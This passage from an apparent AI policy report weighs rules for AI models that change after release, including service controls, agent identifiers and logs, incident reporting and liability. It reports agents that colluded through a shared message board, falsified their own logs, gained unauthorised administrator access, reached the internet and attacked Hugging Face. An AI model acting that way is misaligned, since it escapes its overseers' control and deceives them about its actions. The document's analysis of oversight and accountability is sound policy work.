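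Ansari lists 20 measures that could support such a rule and rates how ready each one is, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already sell the underlying technology | 15 | Identifying customers, counting tokens, filtering outputs, limiting requests, restricting agents' tools, suspending access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside secure hardware; sorting requests by which parts of a model they activate |
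| Five to ten years of research | 2 | A mathematical proof of which model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The top row shows what regulators could build on, not a finished system of control. For example, providers count tokens to bill customers, but officials don't necessarily see the figures. Companies can also withdraw these products. Ansari counts evaluation reports among the 15, but OpenAI had scheduled its platform for producing them to shut down on 30 November 2026. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

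Service rules have an advantage when a model keeps changing, because many of the controls are outside the weights. Daily updates might teach the assistant in case B to refuse less, but they would not alter a separate filter, a limit on requests or the provider's power to close an account. A customer's fine-tuning in case A would also leave these controls in place, as long as the provider hosts the fine-tuned model.

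Existing limits on inference compute are far too loose to prevent the gains in case D. According to the documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000. A customer could make a thousand attempts at one problem in 20 minutes on the lowest tier and 15 seconds on the highest. Companies set these limits to manage capacity and abuse. A limit strict enough to hold back a model's abilities would also stop many businesses from doing ordinary work, and a determined customer could get around it by opening several accounts.

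Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining signals. A host might look at a customer's logs only if an automated filter detected possible misuse and the customer's computing use also jumped. Verified customers with a legitimate reason for both would be exempt. They are unsure whether dangerous uses need enough extra computation to stand out. They also say nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

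These measures work best against people with few resources. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against an ordinary user acting in bad faith, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, because most of the measures need the host to cooperate. Service rules can still be worthwhile if they stop less capable attackers, who are more numerous. They also give some power to countries without large AI developers. These countries have little influence over training, but they can set conditions for services offered to their residents.

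### Duties on systems and agents

Companies that build on a model often know more than its developer about what the finished product can do. Goemans and colleagues would require such a company to test its system and reduce the risks it finds, as model developers do now. This duty would apply when the system is much more capable than the underlying model, especially in coding, cybersecurity or AI research. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests had covered and where they fell short.

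In case D, this would fill a gap in the state laws by placing a duty on the security company that adds a debugger to someone else's model. In case A, an insurance regulator could require the software company to test its tool for discrimination before selling it, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

A regulator would struggle to find the few products that matter among thousands, and testing them all would be wasteful. Goemans and colleagues accept that this is difficult. They also suggest that model developers watch code-sharing sites and public rankings of agents, which may be part of the answer. A system that scores far above its underlying model on a hacking test would be an obvious candidate for review. This monitoring would miss a company that kept its results private.

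Rules for agents cover what an agent may do and who is responsible for it. Goemans and colleagues discuss limits on agents' access and behaviour, standard ways for agents to communicate, and unique identifiers that link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company. They also want several agents tested together, because agents can collude or fail to coordinate in ways that testing one alone would not show. For example, testing a single agent could not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July.

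Identifiers and activity logs suit case C particularly well. If an agent starts giving unreasonable refunds after months of keeping notes, its operator could trace the decisions to that agent, see which notes it had read and restore an earlier version of its memory. The duty to keep these records could begin when an agent gains the power to spend money, change records or contact outsiders without a person's approval. The regulator for the agent's field could enforce it. For example, a financial regulator would examine the logs of a bank's agent.

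The agent must not be able to falsify its own log. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July. Anthropic and Google already attach cryptographic signatures to parts of an agent's reasoning, which lets each company check that the record came from its model. Ansari found this the most robust of the 20 measures, though outsiders cannot yet verify the signatures.

Criminals will not register their agents. Websites and payment companies could refuse to deal with agents that lack an identifier, but that would not stop one that breaks in through a software flaw. Identifiers are more useful for the far more numerous agents run by honest operators who want to find out what went wrong.

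### Reporting incidents

A rule can require the company involved in an incident to report it to a public authority without drawing a line between training and deployment, because the incident itself triggers the duty. SB 53 works this way, but the break-in at Hugging Face triggered none of its disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

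In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably would not cover an agent that only reached the internet, as one did on 26 May, or the agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research cluster, since no outside organisation owned it. Regulators would learn about attacks on other organisations but could miss earlier signs that an attack was coming.

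Voluntary disclosure is incomplete. OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state's reporting form to cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require the form to cover which version of the model was running or what was in an agent's memory, and investigators would need both for a model that changes several times a day. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to wait for the developer to file one.

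The main weakness of reporting is that it comes too late for the first victim. It can still protect others if companies have to report near misses and officials share what they learn. California will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027, but other developers would need to hear within days about a new way of escaping a test environment.

### Liability after the EU's withdrawal

Liability also does not depend on a release date. An injured person sues, and a court decides who should pay. The prospect of paying can make companies more careful beforehand. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to break the law, but notes that they may be hard to find or unable to pay. SB 53 does not solve this problem because, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it imposes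 no downstream liability on developers.

California also did not have to wait for a release to sue OpenAI, but its suit shows the limits of general law. The state seeks a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law of only $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The state may count violations differently, and its request for court orders and OpenAI's profits could matter much more than the penalty.

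In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make private claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving these questions largely to each country's law.

A changing system makes both questions harder. In case A, a rejected applicant would have to show whether the original model, the software company's retraining or the insurer's use caused the discrimination. The companies hold nearly all the evidence, and the version that made the decision may no longer exist.

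The EU's new product liability directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. But it compensates individuals rather than businesses, and discrimination alone does not count as damage. It would therefore not help a company whose servers an agent had attacked, and it would help the applicant in case A only if they had also suffered some other harm.

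Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament think neither the public nor businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Some want new liability laws. Even without them, a duty to keep old versions and logs would help claimants, who can't obtain evidence that a company has deleted.

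### Privacy, small firms and open weights

Monitoring a service means examining what people ask it. Ansari compares the law needed for this to communications surveillance law rather than financial reporting law, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy rules would allow monitoring of individual requests.

Even an accurate filter would expose many innocent people. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning cyberattacks. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If staff read a customer's logs only when a second, independent signal of equal accuracy also flagged that customer, they would examine 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers. Real signals would overlap more, because an honest security company might set off both, but the example shows why Goemans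 and colleagues prefer to combine signals. The loss of privacy is easier to justify for a few severe dangers than for every breach of a provider's terms.

Small firms would fare best under company rules that apply only above a high spending threshold, because they would be exempt. Licensing is riskier for competition, since Goemans and colleagues warn that entry requirements can favour established companies. Duties attached to systems could be the hardest for small firms to meet, because a five-person company may build a product on a frontier model without being able to test that model as its developer would. Limiting those duties to systems with dangerous new abilities or powers would spare most small companies. But exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because a system's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that built it.

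None of these approaches works well for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no host can monitor or limit their use. A company rule can affect such a model only before its developer publishes the weights. Strict monitoring of hosted models could push attackers towards open ones.

Governments can respond by making attacks harder to carry out. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. This protects against attacks planned with an open model, a hosted model or no AI at all, although it doesn't control the models themselves.

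### The approaches and the five cases

| Approach | A: customer fine-tunes a hosted model | B: daily updates from feedback | C: agent keeps notes for months | D: new tools or more inference compute | E: developer-only use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Covers the model provider, but probably not the software company | Good fit: regular reports, with no need to define a new model | Covers the developer, but may miss notes that customers hold | Covers the developer's own additions, not an outsider's | Good fit: duties apply without a release |
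| Service | Outside filters and account controls still work | The host can keep controls separate from the changing weights | The host sees notes sent with a request, but perhaps not the whole memory | The host can limit compute, at a cost to honest customers | Little effect if the developer runs its own machines |
| System or agent | The software company tests for discrimination | The provider tests the assistant as a product | Good fit: identifiers, logs and restoring earlier notes | Good fit: whoever adds the tools tests the result | Works only if the law covers internal agents |
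| Incident reporting | Works if someone recognises the biased decisions | Useful if reports identify the version | Useful if reports include the agent's memory | Must cover outside builders as well as developers | Good fit if it covers training and near misses |
| Liability | Claimants may struggle to show which company caused the harm | The provider made the updates, but the cause may be hard to trace | The operator is the likeliest defendant | Responsibility may be split between developer and builder | Outsiders can sue after harm, if they learn who caused it |
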